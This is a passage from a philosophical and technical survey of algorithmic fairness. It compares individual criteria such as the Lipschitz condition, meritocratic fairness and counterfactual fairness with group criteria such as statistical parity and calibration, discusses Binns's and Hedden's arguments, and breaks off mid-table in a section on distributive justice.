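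The rule therefore guarantees parity only between groups that are already similar under the metric. If the original lender's scores were calibrated within each group, they would average 0.6 in group A and 0.3 in group B. The earthmover distance between the groups would be at least 0.3, so the rule would permit a gap of 30 percentage points in approval rates, the same as the lender's current gap.

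For groups that differ this much, Dwork and colleagues propose "fair affirmative action." In their example, a minority makes up a tenth of the population, and the metric separates everyone into two clusters, one with low credit scores and one with high. In a population of 1,000, the low cluster would contain 90 of the 100 minority members and 90 of the 900 others. The rule allows a lender to show its better offer to the high cluster and a plainer one to the low cluster. A lender hostile to the minority could then replace the plainer offer with an insulting one and drive away 90% of the minority but only 10% of the majority.

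Adding statistical parity to the rule would stop this but also make the clusters useless to the lender. Let p be the chance of seeing the better offer in the low cluster and q the chance in the high one. Parity requires 0.9p + 0.1q = 0.1p + 0.9q, which is true only if p = q, so everyone would have to get the same chance of seeing the better offer.

The solution keeps parity but relaxes the Lipschitz condition between the groups, requiring it only within each group. The designer first matches each minority member to a lottery over majority members, so that the matches together cover the majority evenly and the total distance between matched people is as small as possible. Similar minority members must get similar lotteries. The lender then solves its linear program for the majority only, with a loss function that also counts its losses on the matched minority members. Each minority member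 receives the treatment of a majority member drawn from their lottery.

A minority applicant may now get a better offer than a majority applicant with the same credit score. Dwork and colleagues prove that such departures from the rule are limited, on average, by the distance between matched people. They also think this method protects better against the self-fulfilling prophecy than parity alone, because it discourages matching people who are far apart. They leave open how to handle several protected groups that overlap.

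They mention a second option, changing the metric. One argument for affirmative action is that measured differences do not reflect potential that unequal access to resources has left undeveloped. On that view, the strongest minority applicants really are similar to the strongest majority applicants, and a metric that puts them far apart is wrong. Changing the metric keeps the rule intact, but whoever chooses d must then decide how much past injustice should count.

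### Merit and counterfactuals

The Lipschitz condition doesn't specify which of two similar people should get the better chance, so a lender could give the applicant at 0.59 a slightly better chance than the one at 0.61. Dwork and colleagues allow this deliberately, since one advertiser may be looking for people with good credit and another for people with poor credit. Ben-David and colleagues consider it a defect, because a person who complains of unfairness normally has to show that they were treated worse than someone else.

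*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) specifies which of two applicants a lender may favor. The lender repeatedly chooses among applicants from k different populations, and learns how good a choice was only after making it. An applicant's quality is the expected return from choosing them. The lender is fair if, with high probability, it never gives one applicant a better chance than another unless the first has higher quality. Later papers call this meritocratic fairness. Unlike the Lipschitz condition, it allows a lender to always choose an applicant of quality 0.61 over one of quality 0.59.

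A profit-seeking lender that knew every applicant's quality would satisfy this criterion automatically. Joseph and colleagues show that the criterion slows learning when the lender has to discover quality. The lender may not favour an applicant until it is confident that the applicant is better, so the paper's algorithm gives equal chances to all applicants whose plausible ranges of quality overlap, directly or through a chain of others. In the simplest version of the problem, where each of k populations has one fixed average quality, an ordinary learner starts to do well after a number of rounds proportional to k, while a fair learner can need a number proportional to k³. When quality depends on an applicant's features, the delay is moderate if the relationship is linear, but it grows exponentially with the number of features if an applicant is good only when several unknown conditions all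 hold.

Fleisher objects that oppressive structures affect who has merit in the first place, so a method that rewards merit is likely to reproduce them. Joseph and colleagues partly address this problem by letting the relationship between features and quality differ by population, so that a college could give test scores less weight among wealthy applicants who had tutors. This corrects for features that misrepresent merit, but it doesn't help someone who is a worse credit risk because of past deprivation.

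Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, go further back, to what caused an applicant's features. They call a prediction counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. With Ŷ for the prediction, X for the person's other features, and Ŷ(G ← h) for the prediction in the imagined case where the person's group is h, the condition is

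P(Ŷ(G ← g) = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ(G ← h) = y | X = x, G = g)

for every prediction y and every other group h. To calculate the right-hand side, one needs a causal model, which specifies how each feature depends on others and on unobserved background factors. One first infers the person's background factors from what one has observed, then sets the group to h, and finally works out what the remaining features and the prediction would have been.

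Their best-known example is about car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of a certain race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Let U be a driver's aggressiveness, which also equals their accident rate, and let their taste for red cars be U + 1 if they belong to that race and U otherwise. An insurer that sets prices by taste alone overcharges every member of the race by 1. If it also uses race, it can subtract the 1 to recover U and charge equally aggressive drivers the same.

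The insurer could not do this by checking the simpler condition that Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe, which changes the recorded group and leaves every other feature as it is. The price based on taste alone would meet that condition because it does not use race. Kusner and colleagues require everything that depends on race to change along with it.

The simplest way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to predict only from factors that the protected attribute does not influence. Suppose a qualified worker applies for a loan after a prejudiced employer refused to hire her because of her race. She would default because she has no job. Even a perfect prediction of default is counterfactually unfair, because she would have repaid had her race been different. A lender that relied on her qualifications instead might approve her while expecting to lose the money, so the lender would bear part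 of the cost of the employer's prejudice.

Counterfactual fairness compares a person with a hypothetical version of the same person, so it needs a causal model rather than a similarity metric. Kusner and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption, and different causal models can fit the same data. If the background factors in the model are distributed alike in every group, a predictor that uses only those factors will also satisfy statistical parity, because it will have the same approval rate in every group. But a classifier can satisfy parity without being counterfactually fair. One that approves only black men and white women can satisfy parity by race, yet it would reverse its decision about every applicant if only their race were different. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) responds to a paper that had treated the two criteria as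 basically the same.

### Where the metric could come from

Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying a metric is one of the hardest parts of their approach. Ben-David and colleagues say more bluntly that the approach leaves the problem of defining fair decisions to whoever has to find the right similarity function. Benítez-Peña and colleagues say that individual fairness has been less common than group fairness in applied work because such a function is difficult to specify.

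One option is to use an existing similarity metric. Dwork and colleagues suggest credit scores, and a cardiology system that finds patients similar to the one a doctor is treating. Fleisher doubts that a tool built for diagnosis would include the moral judgements needed for fairness.

A developer could also learn the metric from data, by finding which features predict the outcome and treating people as similar when they match on those features. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, objects that this uses a second predictive algorithm to assess the first. If the second algorithm also has to be fair, applying the Lipschitz condition to it would require another metric, and so on without end. If it doesn't have to be fair, it is unclear why anyone should trust it. Eva adds that several models often predict equally well while relying on different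 features, so the data may not determine a single metric. Dwork and colleagues raise the possibility of letting people choose which of their attributes count. Eva replies that a minority applicant with an optimistic view of race relations might choose a metric that fails to detect racial bias, and it would be odd if that choice made a biased decision fair.

Most recent work asks people to judge who is similar to whom. Fleisher objects that human judges share biases, many of them unconscious. Averaging over many judges cancels out random errors but not shared ones. If judges typically see a black and a white applicant with identical files as 0.1 apart, asking a thousand of them will produce a very precise estimate of 0.1. Fleisher does not reject human judgement, since all moral theory depends on it at some point. Just as philosophers test their intuitions against general principles, he recommends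 checking a learned metric against group criteria, which can reveal a bias in the aggregate.

Researchers have made it easier to collect judgements of similarity. Bechavod, Jung and Wu, in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020), replaced the metric with an auditor who points out unfair pairs of decisions without having to quantify similarity. Olson, Deng and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026), ask questions such as "is person i more similar to j or to k?", which are easier to answer than "how far apart are i and j?" They assume that the true metric is a weighted distance between feature lists, and that people's answers are noisy but more likely to be right when the difference between the two distances is large. Under these assumptions, they prove that their algorithm quickly converges on the true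 metric. In their experiments, a classifier that was fair by the estimated metric was about as fair by the true one. *FairExpand* (2025) deals with data about people in networks, where developers know how similar two people are for only some pairs.

These methods use fewer and easier questions. They don't resolve Fleisher's objection, because a model that treats wrong answers as noise can't detect a bias that everyone shares. Ben-David and colleagues add that such methods only work if the rough form of the metric is known in advance.

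*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) addresses the more basic problem of which features belong in the metric. It describes an experiment on tools that predict reoffending. Crowdworkers see pairs of defendants whom a candidate similarity function rates as very similar but who have very different risk scores, and judge whether the difference is fair. If the function is good, such differences should seem unfair, so it counts against the function when many workers find them fair. Comparing a function that includes race with one that omits all the disputed features then indicates whether race should be in the metric. The design makes the moral choice explicit but bases it on crowdworkers' opinions.

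### Whether the rule can define fairness

Fleisher argues that even with a perfect similarity metric, treating similar people similarly would not be enough for fairness. A college that rejects every applicant treats similar applicants similarly. A court's risk tool that follows the rule would still follow it if its designers raised everyone's score by the same large amount for no reason. Everyone affected has grounds for complaint, but neither case violates the rule.

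A defender could reply that these people suffer a wrong of another kind. Ben-David and colleagues similarly hold that a decision about one person can be right or wrong by itself, but is fair or unfair only in relation to how others fare. Fleisher answers that a rejected applicant who called the treatment unfair would not seem to be misusing the word, and that if the word did have this narrow meaning, a guarantee of fairness would be worth less. The second point seems stronger because it doesn't depend on how people use "unfair". An example from Ben-David and colleagues supports it. If a lender approves one of several very similar applicants and refuses the rest, the smallest change that satisfies the rule is to refuse the approved applicant too, which is again levelling down, this time among persons.

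Fleisher next argues that treating similar people similarly can't be what defines fairness. He imagines two universities that take race into account in admissions. One has learned from its past decisions to prefer white applicants, a preference that predicts success well because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. The other adds points to black applicants' test scores to make up for possible bias in the test and for less access to preparation. Its metric might treat a black applicant who scored 1250 as similar to a white applicant who scored 1400. Each university can construct a metric by which it treats similar applicants similarly, so saying that the second is fairer already requires a view about which uses of race are fair.

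The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that "treat like cases alike" has no content. If "alike" meant alike in every respect, the principle would apply to nobody, and if it meant alike in some respect, everyone would have to be treated the same. It must therefore mean alike in the respects that matter morally, and identifying those requires a standard that specifies who should get what. Applying that standard to everyone it covers already treats like cases alike, so the principle adds nothing.

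Burton (1982), in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*, replied that Westen's argument would make legal rules empty too. The US Constitution protects freedom of speech, for example, but its words don't settle whether a state may punish someone for hanging the governor in effigy. A court has to judge whether the act is more like a speech against the governor or more like hanging a person. If needing a further judgement of likeness makes a principle empty, then so are rules like this one, and Burton takes this to show that Westen's method of argument proves too much.

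Burton gives a reason to keep the principle but concedes that it must be supplemented from outside, which is all Fleisher's argument requires. One part of Westen's charge does not apply to the Lipschitz condition. A lender that approves everyone who scores at least 0.60, without exception, treats like cases alike in Westen's sense. It still violates the Lipschitz condition, because applicants at 0.59 and 0.61 are nearly alike and fare very differently. The condition therefore goes beyond the consistent application of a standard by requiring that small differences not have large effects. That requirement is a substantive moral claim, and the driving age is a reason to doubt that it holds everywhere.

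Fleisher also considers using the metric more modestly, to collect moral judgements that people have already made so that a computer can look for violations. He finds this promising where a coherent metric exists, but argues that sometimes none does. Suppose a university cannot decide between Bridget, who has done charity work, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then retakes a test and gains 20 points. The committee still can't decide, which seems reasonable, although Claire is clearly a better applicant than before. If indecision means that both applicants are equally far from the ideal applicant, Alice, then Bridget is as far from Alice as Claire was before the retake, and also as far as Claire is after it. But Claire is closer to Alice after the retake than before. No set of distances can satisfy all three conditions.

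The argument depends on reading indecision as exactly equal distance. A committee could put the new Claire 0.01 closer to the ideal than Bridget and admit that the figure is rough. Because the Lipschitz condition only limits differences in treatment, an error of 0.01 in the metric would change the permitted gap in their chances by about one percentage point. The objection is more serious when the values conflict sharply, because there may be no way to say even roughly how far apart two applicants are. Fleisher suggests ranking pairs by similarity without assigning numbers, but notes that this would constrain decisions less. He recommends individual fairness as one tool among several. A clear violation is stronger evidence of unfairness than passing the test is of fairness.

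### Base rate tracking

Eva thinks the problem of the metric can't be solved for persons but is easy to solve for groups. A person either repays or doesn't, and that fact alone doesn't show how similar the person is to anyone else. A group has a base rate, and two groups are as similar with respect to repayment as their base rates are. Base rate tracking therefore requires that the difference between two groups' average scores equal the difference between their base rates. The Lipschitz condition, applied to groups instead of persons, rules out only a larger difference in scores. Base rate tracking also rules out a smaller one, so groups with different base rates must get different average scores.

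In the loan example, where the base rates are 60% and 30%, base rate tracking requires the average scores to be 0.3 apart. Any score that is calibrated within groups passes. So does a score that averages 0.7 in group A and 0.4 in group B, which is too high for both. Base rate tracking has the same weakness as the Lipschitz condition in Fleisher's example of the court. Eva also allows a version that compares ratios instead of differences. That version would reject this score, but it would accept one that averaged 0.66 and 0.33, which is a tenth higher than each base rate.

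Base rate tracking also does not avoid the moral judgements that a metric requires. In Fleisher's first university, racism lowers black students' rate of success, so base rate tracking would require their average score to be correspondingly lower. Eva replies that such criteria apply only to the predictions, and that a decision-maker can still give preference to a disadvantaged group afterwards. He also argues that the Lipschitz condition would do no better here if developers based the metric on whatever predicts success. That is true, but Dwork and colleagues allow the metric to correct for disadvantage, which a base rate cannot do. Eva also cites a proof by Stewart and colleagues that base rate tracking is incompatible with equalized odds except in trivial cases.

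Base rate tracking and the Lipschitz condition differ most clearly in the case of the self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose a lender swaps the scores of a well-qualified and a poorly qualified applicant in group B. The group's average stays the same, so base rate tracking doesn't detect the swap, while the Lipschitz condition with a suitable metric would. Eva replies that this advantage means little as long as nobody has a suitable metric. He also points out that if the lender swaps many scores, other group criteria such as equal error rates or calibration will usually reveal it. He doubts that a swap within group B is an injustice to the group at all, since one member gains what another loses, but he grants that the well-qualified applicant has been treated unfairly compared with the other one. If the lender makes only one such swap in a large group, the group's rates will hardly change, and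 the applicant can only complain that someone less qualified got the better score.

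## How the two kinds of criteria differ and whether they conflict

The applicant who loses out in Eva's swap can prove the unfairness by pointing to one other person. An applicant who objects that the lender approves 60% of group A but only 30% of group B can't do this, because the objection concerns everyone who applied. Ben-David and colleagues base a formal test on this difference.

### Evidence sets

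Ben-David and colleagues think that a decision is fair or unfair only in relation to how others fare, so they require every fairness criterion, whether group or individual, to rest on comparisons between cases. For an individual criterion, they also require that whenever a decision rule violates it, some set of at most k cases is enough to prove the violation, where k is a fixed number. They call this an evidence set, and it must still prove the violation no matter who else applies or what the lender decides about them.

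Suppose the individual criterion requires the same decision for any two applicants whose scores are within 0.05 of each other. Four people apply, and then four more.

| Applicant | Group | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 0.80 | Approved |
| A2 | A | 0.61 | Approved |
| B1 | B | 0.60 | Refused |
| B2 | B | 0.30 | Refused |
| *Later:* A3 | A | 0.20 | Refused |
| A4 | A | 0.10 | Refused |
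| B3 | B | 0.90 | Approved |
| B4 | B | 0.70 | Approved |

After the first four applications, the lender has approved everyone in group A and nobody in group B, so it fails statistical parity. It also breaks the similarity criterion, because it approved A2 and rejected B1, who are only 0.01 apart. After all eight applications, it has approved half of each group and satisfies parity without having changed any earlier decision. The first four decisions therefore could not prove that the lender would violate parity overall. The decisions on A2 and B1 still prove that it broke the similarity criterion, however many more people apply.

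A larger set of applicants would not help, because for each person in the set, one can add someone from the other group who gets the same decision. Both groups then have the same numbers of approvals and refusals, so parity holds. If each added person also has the same true outcome as their counterpart, equal opportunity and equalized odds hold too, so these criteria also fail the test.

Two people are enough to prove a breach of the Lipschitz condition or of meritocratic fairness, but other individual criteria require more. Ben-David and colleagues suggest a criterion that forbids refusing an applicant whose features lie between those of approved applicants. If income is the only feature, proving a breach takes three people, such as two approved applicants earning 30,000 and 50,000 and a refused one earning 40,000. With d features, d + 2 people are always enough.

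Counterfactual fairness fits this scheme badly, although many researchers classify it as an individual criterion. A violation may involve only one actual applicant, but Ben-David and colleagues require at least two.

A bad criterion can pass the test. For example, a rule that applicants with the same initials must get the same decision would pass, since two applicants with the same initials and different decisions would show that the rule had been broken.

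### Group scores from individual evidence

Evidence sets can also be used to compare groups while identifying who was wronged. Among the eight applicants, B1 is the only one whom the lender refused despite approving someone similar. One in four applicants in group B was therefore mistreated, and none in group A, even though both groups have a 50% approval rate. Anyone who doubts the one-in-four figure can compare B1's file with A2's, whereas a gap in approval rates doesn't identify any applicant whom the lender should have approved.

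Ben-David and colleagues also propose scores for how easily a mistreated person could find evidence. If these eight kinds of applicant were equally common in a large pool and B1 learned of one randomly chosen decision, the chance that it concerned someone like A2 would be 1 in 8. With ten decisions, the chance that at least one did would be 74%. Such scores could be a rough guide to the lender's legal exposure if applicants could see each other's files, which real applicants rarely can. A stricter score also counts comparisons with people who might have applied. On that score, B1 has a complaint even if nobody like A2 ever applies, as long as the lender would have approved such a person.

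All these scores require the criterion to specify who was mistreated, which the Lipschitz condition doesn't do. A score that counted everyone involved in a breach would count one person in four in each group, so it would show no difference between them. Ben-David and colleagues use such an example to prove that a score can't detect unequal mistreatment of groups unless the criterion specifies who was mistreated. In lending, one can usually assume that approval is better than refusal. Where people want different things, Ben-David and colleagues' framework lets each person have their own ranking of the possible decisions.

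Ben-David and colleagues describe these scores as measures of "structural injustice", which they define, following Hertweck and colleagues, as departures from a just distribution that fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Political philosophers usually mean something broader, and Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions don't address the power structures behind injustice. Their scores can also miss a large gap between groups. If B1 had scored 0.40 instead of 0.60, none of the first four applicants would have had a complaint, and both group scores would have been zero even though the lender had approved all of group A and none of group B. Past injustice might explain B1's 0.40, but the group scores could reflect that only if the similarity metric already corrected for it.

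### What parity does to similar persons

A lender can satisfy one family of criteria and break the other, as the eight applicants show. Two results support the stronger claim that satisfying one can force a lender to break the other. In one direction, Dwork and colleagues' earthmover result shows that their rule guarantees parity only between groups that are already similar. Benítez-Peña and colleagues give an argument for the other direction. Suppose a model's predictions are higher for one group, and a developer then makes the smallest adjustment that gives both groups the same distribution of predictions. The adjustment must depend on group membership, so for some prediction, two people from different groups get different results even though their features and original predictions were identical. The distance between them is zero, so the Lipschitz condition allows no difference.

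The argument needs the condition about changing as little as possible, because giving everyone the same prediction satisfies both criteria. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, exclude such useless solutions by considering only the most accurate ones. They prove, under mild assumptions, that the most accurate adjustment that achieves parity breaks the Lipschitz condition unless the predictions already satisfied parity. The same is true of every optimal compromise that gives up some accuracy to reduce the gap.

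For example, suppose two groups of equal size have the same spread of scores, but group A's scores are all 0.30 higher. The most accurate way to give the groups the same distribution is to lower every score in group A by 0.15 and raise every score in group B by 0.15. Two applicants, one from each group, who both started at 0.50 then have scores of 0.35 and 0.65. If the lender closes only a third of the gap between the groups, these applicants end up 0.10 apart, and if it closes two thirds, they end up 0.20 apart. In this example, any reduction in the gap between the groups creates a gap of the same size between applicants from different groups who started with the same score.

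A looser individual criterion requires only that people less than ε apart get results less than δ apart, so even equals can get slightly different results. With ε at 0.05 and δ at 0.10, the lender in the example could reduce the gap from 0.30 to 0.25. Xu and Strohmer prove that when ε is smaller than δ, at least some of the best compromises between accuracy and parity meet the requirement.

They leave lotteries out of their analysis. Making the decisions random enough could satisfy both criteria, but they consider this arguably unfair too, because applicants' qualifications would matter less.

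In experiments on real datasets, Zhou (2022), in *Group vs. individual algorithmic fairness*, also found that improving group fairness generally reduced individual fairness, even though the models could not use the protected attribute. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, describe Zhou's test on the Adult data, where the model used five features, such as age and education, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The protected attribute was sex or race, and Zhou edited the data before training to bring the groups closer to parity.

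Zhou then simulated groups to control how far apart they were. The greater the earthmover distance between them, the more individual fairness fell when the model satisfied group fairness. The loss was more likely when the distance came from a difference in averages than from a difference in spread. This may be because closing a gap in averages moves everyone, as in the example above, whereas matching the spreads of two groups with the same average hardly moves people near the middle, where many cut-offs lie.

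Developers commonly respond to the conflict by trying to balance the two kinds of criteria. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe a widely used approach in which developers train a model with one penalty for gaps between groups and another for treating similar persons differently, and choose a weight for each. Speicher and colleagues, as Wu and colleagues report, split a single index of unfairness into a part between groups and a part within them. Reducing one part can increase the other. Neither method helps developers decide how much each kind of unfairness should count.

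### Binns's argument that the conflict is only apparent

Binns (2020) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that this approach starts from a misconception, because individual and group fairness measures can conflict without representing conflicting principles.

The first premise is that both families can express the same egalitarian aims. Researchers usually justify individual fairness by the principle of treating like cases alike, and group fairness by egalitarianism. But treating like cases alike requires an outside standard of likeness, as Westen argued, and egalitarian theories can supply one for a similarity metric. Luck egalitarians, for example, hold that people may be worse off because of their own choices but not because of bad luck. If two applicants get the same exam score but one sat the exam in a second language, a luck egalitarian might count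 that applicant as better qualified. A metric that did the same would correct for a disadvantage while still comparing persons.

Binns's second premise is a reply to people who prefer individual fairness because it seems to treat people as individuals. Legal philosophers call that ideal individualised justice, and it requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own, without generalising from similar past cases. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case, and people appeal to it when they want officials to have discretion or want a human involved in automated decisions. No predictive model can satisfy it, because a model scores every applicant by how earlier borrowers with the same recorded features behaved. Binns infers that individual fairness is a special case of group fairness, with one group for each combination of recorded features.

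The inference seems too strong. Ben-David and colleagues' definitions give it some support, since the members of an evidence set are combinations of features, and people with identical files therefore count as one case. But their test still distinguishes a criterion that compares two files from one that compares two averages. Binns's premise shows that individual fairness can't be defended as respecting what is unique about each person, but it doesn't follow that the two families of criteria impose the same kind of requirement.

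The third premise is that apparent conflicts come from unstated assumptions about where a disparity arose. In Binns's main lending example, a bank finds that men in its records repaid more often than women. It might conclude that the gap is unjust, because its clerks gave men more time to pay and because women were more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. Or it might conclude, perhaps implausibly, that the gap reflects personal choices. Binns matches each conclusion with a measure from both families:

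| Assumed source of the disparity | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unjust structures | Similarity after adjusting features for group membership | Statistical parity |
| Personal choices | Similarity on the features as recorded | Equal calibration |

Measures in the same row are compatible, and conflicts arise between measures in different rows. Researchers usually discuss the conflict between similarity on the recorded features and statistical parity. But adjusted similarity also conflicts with equal calibration, and in that case the individual measure, not the group measure, corrects for injustice. Binns sees the COMPAS dispute as a conflict between the same two assumptions, although both sides used group criteria.

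The two rows correspond to two assumptions that Binns takes from Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016). Friedler et al. distinguish the qualities a decision-maker cares about, such as an applicant's self-control, from the imperfect measures available, such as answers to a survey. The first assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measures reflect the qualities accurately. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups do not differ in these qualities, so any difference in the measures comes from structural bias. The data can't be used to tell which assumption is true, because they contain only the measures. Binns adds that both could be false. For instance, a disadvantaged group might turn out to be better qualified than everyone else once one accounts for bias.

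The earthmover result supports Binns's claim about the first row. If we assume that the groups whose scores are 0.30 apart are really equal, we can add 0.30 to every score in group B before measuring similarity. The two groups then have the same distribution, so the earthmover distance between them is zero and every classifier that obeys the Lipschitz condition also satisfies parity. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) similarly avoids the conflict by training a model on data that represent an imagined world without the group differences. Both approaches remove the conflict by assuming something about where the differences came from, so people who reject that assumption still face the conflict.

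Even people who agree about the source of a disparity may disagree about what to do. If clerks were stricter with women, the records understate women's reliability, and correcting the records should improve the predictions. Unpredictable expenses, however, do make a loan harder to repay. Someone can think it unjust that these expenses fall mostly on women and still doubt that this bank should bear the losses, or that a woman who defaults is better off for having had the loan. Binns acknowledges that how far a particular decision-maker must correct such inequalities is a further and more politically fraught question.

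An assumption about a group may also be false of some of its members. In another of Binns's examples, a college decides that adversity costs applicants from group A an average of 100 points on an admissions test, so it treats a score of 1500 from group A like a score of 1600 from group B. Binns holds that rejected applicants from group B can't call this unfair unless they dispute the assumption that the groups are really equal. But someone from group B who worked nights throughout school could accept that assumption and still object that a wealthy applicant from group A gets the adjustment. Luck egalitarians should take this objection seriously, because their theory is about the luck of persons. The college could adjust for each applicant's own circumstances instead, but it would need much more information, and the groups' acceptance rates might not be equal. So people who share Binns's egalitarian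 aims can still disagree about when a group average is a good enough stand-in for a person's circumstances.

### People, coins and rooms

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021) describes a thought experiment in which the source of any disparity is clear. Each person receives a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts whose coins will land heads. It uses the number on each person's coin as their risk score, predicts heads if the score is above 0.5, and ignores the rooms. Hedden considers this algorithm perfectly fair, and no other can be expected to predict as well.

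In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. Room A then has 9 + 1 = 10 heads and room B has 6 + 4 = 10, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Average score, coins that land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
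| Average score, coins that land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Correct among heads predictions | 75% | 60% |
| Correct among tails predictions | 87.5% | 60% |
| All errors | 20% | 40% |

Of the eleven group criteria Hedden checks, the algorithm satisfies only calibration within groups. It also satisfies Eva's base rate tracking, which is not on Hedden's list, because the average score is 0.5 in both rooms. The impossibility results, which depend on unequal base rates, can't explain the ten violations. The rooms differ in how clear their cases are. Most coins in room A have biases far from 0.5, so the algorithm makes few mistakes there, while all the coins in room B have biases close to 0.5.

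If the distance between two people is the difference between their labels, the risk scores satisfy the Lipschitz condition exactly. The yes-or-no predictions do not, because they rely on a cut-off, but they never rank someone with a lower chance of heads above someone with a higher one. To reach statistical parity, the algorithm could predict tails for two people in room A with 0.75 coins. It would still predict heads for people in room B with 0.6 coins, so either of the two people in room A could point to one of them as evidence of unfair treatment.

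This result partly supports Binns. The labels are accurate and no injustice produced them, so the criteria recommended in Binns's table are similarity on the recorded features and calibration, and the risk scores satisfy both. Nobody has a principled reason to demand equal rates between the rooms. But similarity and parity still conflict, even though everyone agrees about the source of the disparity and heads are equally common in both rooms. So the difference between Binns's two assumptions can't explain every such conflict. Some arise because the available information separates likely from unlikely cases better in one group than in the other.

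Hedden's case is contrived. Sorting these forty people at random into two rooms of twenty would produce exactly this division about once in 138 billion tries. He concedes that real groups with equal base rates probably have more similar distributions of risk. But Hedden concludes only that the ten criteria are not necessary for fairness, and one possible case is enough to show that.

The argument also extends beyond coins. Suppose an algorithm predicts loan defaults, and each borrower's score matches their actual probability of default. Some borrowers may have poor prospects because of past injustice. If the borrowers are split at random between two rooms, the error rates may differ, but the algorithm doesn't treat anyone unfairly because of their room.

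Hedden's claims are about whether a prediction is unfair to individuals because of their group. Decisions that use a fair prediction can still be unjust, and a violated criterion may be evidence that something is wrong with the algorithm. Where possible, Hedden would leave a fair algorithm alone and address the injustice elsewhere. Similarly, a city worried that a congestion charge burdens poor drivers could keep the charge simple and cut their income tax. Where this isn't feasible, Hedden thinks there can be good reason to modify or abandon even a fair algorithm.

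### Replies to Hedden

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept that the coin case refutes the ten criteria as conditions on all fair predictions, but deny that it settles anything about most machine learning predictions. One can estimate a coin's chance of heads by flipping it a thousand times, but a court can't release the same defendant a thousand times, so the developers of COMPAS had to use data about other defendants.

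Viganò and colleagues think this difference matters morally. They compare a car insurer that sets a driver's premium from that driver's own record with one that uses the accidents of other people of similar age and sex. The driver isn't responsible for how those other people drive. Viganò and colleagues appeal to a principle that decision-makers should treat people as individuals, much like the individualised justice that Binns discusses. Stronger reasons can override this principle. An emergency doctor may rely on statistics about patients of the same race if this improves the chance of saving someone's life. But predictions from other people's data need a justification, and large overall benefits may not be enough. Fairness might also require that the harm from mistakes be proportionate across groups, and a criterion such as equalized odds might specify what "proportionate" means.

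The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer doubts the underlying distinction, because even evidence about one person supports a prediction only through generalisations. Viganò and colleagues reply that one can generalise from a person's own past without treating them as an instance of a type. This works when the person's history is long enough to reveal a frequency, but they acknowledge that histories are rarely that long for the events that machine learning predicts.

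Viganò and colleagues argue only that Hedden has not ruled out group criteria for most real predictions, not that any particular criterion is necessary. Even this is harder to defend because Hedden extends the argument to loan defaults, where algorithms learn from other people's data. Borrowers might object to a lender that judges them by the records of strangers, but people in both rooms have that objection, and it isn't clear why a difference in error rates between two arbitrary rooms should make it any stronger. Viganò and colleagues could answer that mistakes must be proportionate between races or sexes but not between rooms, but they would then need to explain what makes those groups different.

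*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* questions whether calibration, the one criterion Hedden doesn't reject, is necessary for fairness. It argues that people don't consider a lack of calibration enough to show unfair bias in ordinary hiring decisions, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. If calibration isn't necessary, a developer may be free to adjust a model to reduce a gap in false positive rates, even if this makes the model less well calibrated.

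Calibration seems less appealing in another of Hedden's cases. Suppose the coins have no labels, but we know that everyone in room A has a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 0.3 chance. An algorithm can then be calibrated within groups only if it scores people by their room, because one that ignored the rooms would have to give everyone the same score. If fairness required both calibration and ignoring group membership, no algorithm could be fair here, and Hedden would sooner give up the second requirement. Few people would object to scoring by room, but if the groups were races, the same calculation would mean judging every person by race alone.

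Hedden lists several ways rooms differ from races. Nobody has a history of oppression because of their room, and a person's room doesn't affect which coin they have. Race can affect both how people have been treated and which features an algorithm finds in their files. These differences explain why a gap in error rates between races is better evidence of injustice than a gap between rooms, but they don't make the ten criteria necessary for fairness in general. Anyone who thinks the gap between races also matters in itself needs a reason that applies to races and not to rooms. The criteria can't provide one, because their formulas are the same for both.

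## Why theories of distributive justice count persons

Most theories of distributive justice compare persons rather than groups, even though they seem the obvious place to look for a reason to care about gaps between races and not about gaps between rooms. The arguments for comparing persons come from separate debates about utilitarianism, equality, minority rights and the state, and they don't all support the same conclusion.

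### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Normative individualism is the view that only individual persons matter morally in their own right. Methodological individualism is the view that facts about individuals, such as their traits, beliefs and choices, ultimately explain all social facts. A third view is that justice should compare only the shares of persons. In *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, Lyon (2022) divides normative individualism into two claims, that real human beings, including future people, are what ultimately matters, and that each of them has the same basic importance. Lyon thinks that nearly all liberal political thought rests on normative individualism.

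One can accept the first claim and reject the second. *Rawls's political ontology* (Pettit, 2005) gives an example about group judgements that also works for a bank. Suppose a bank grants a loan if the applicant has enough income and a clean credit record. Three officers vote on each condition, and the bank acts on the majority's answers.

| | Enough income? | Clean record? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
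| First officer | Yes | No | No |
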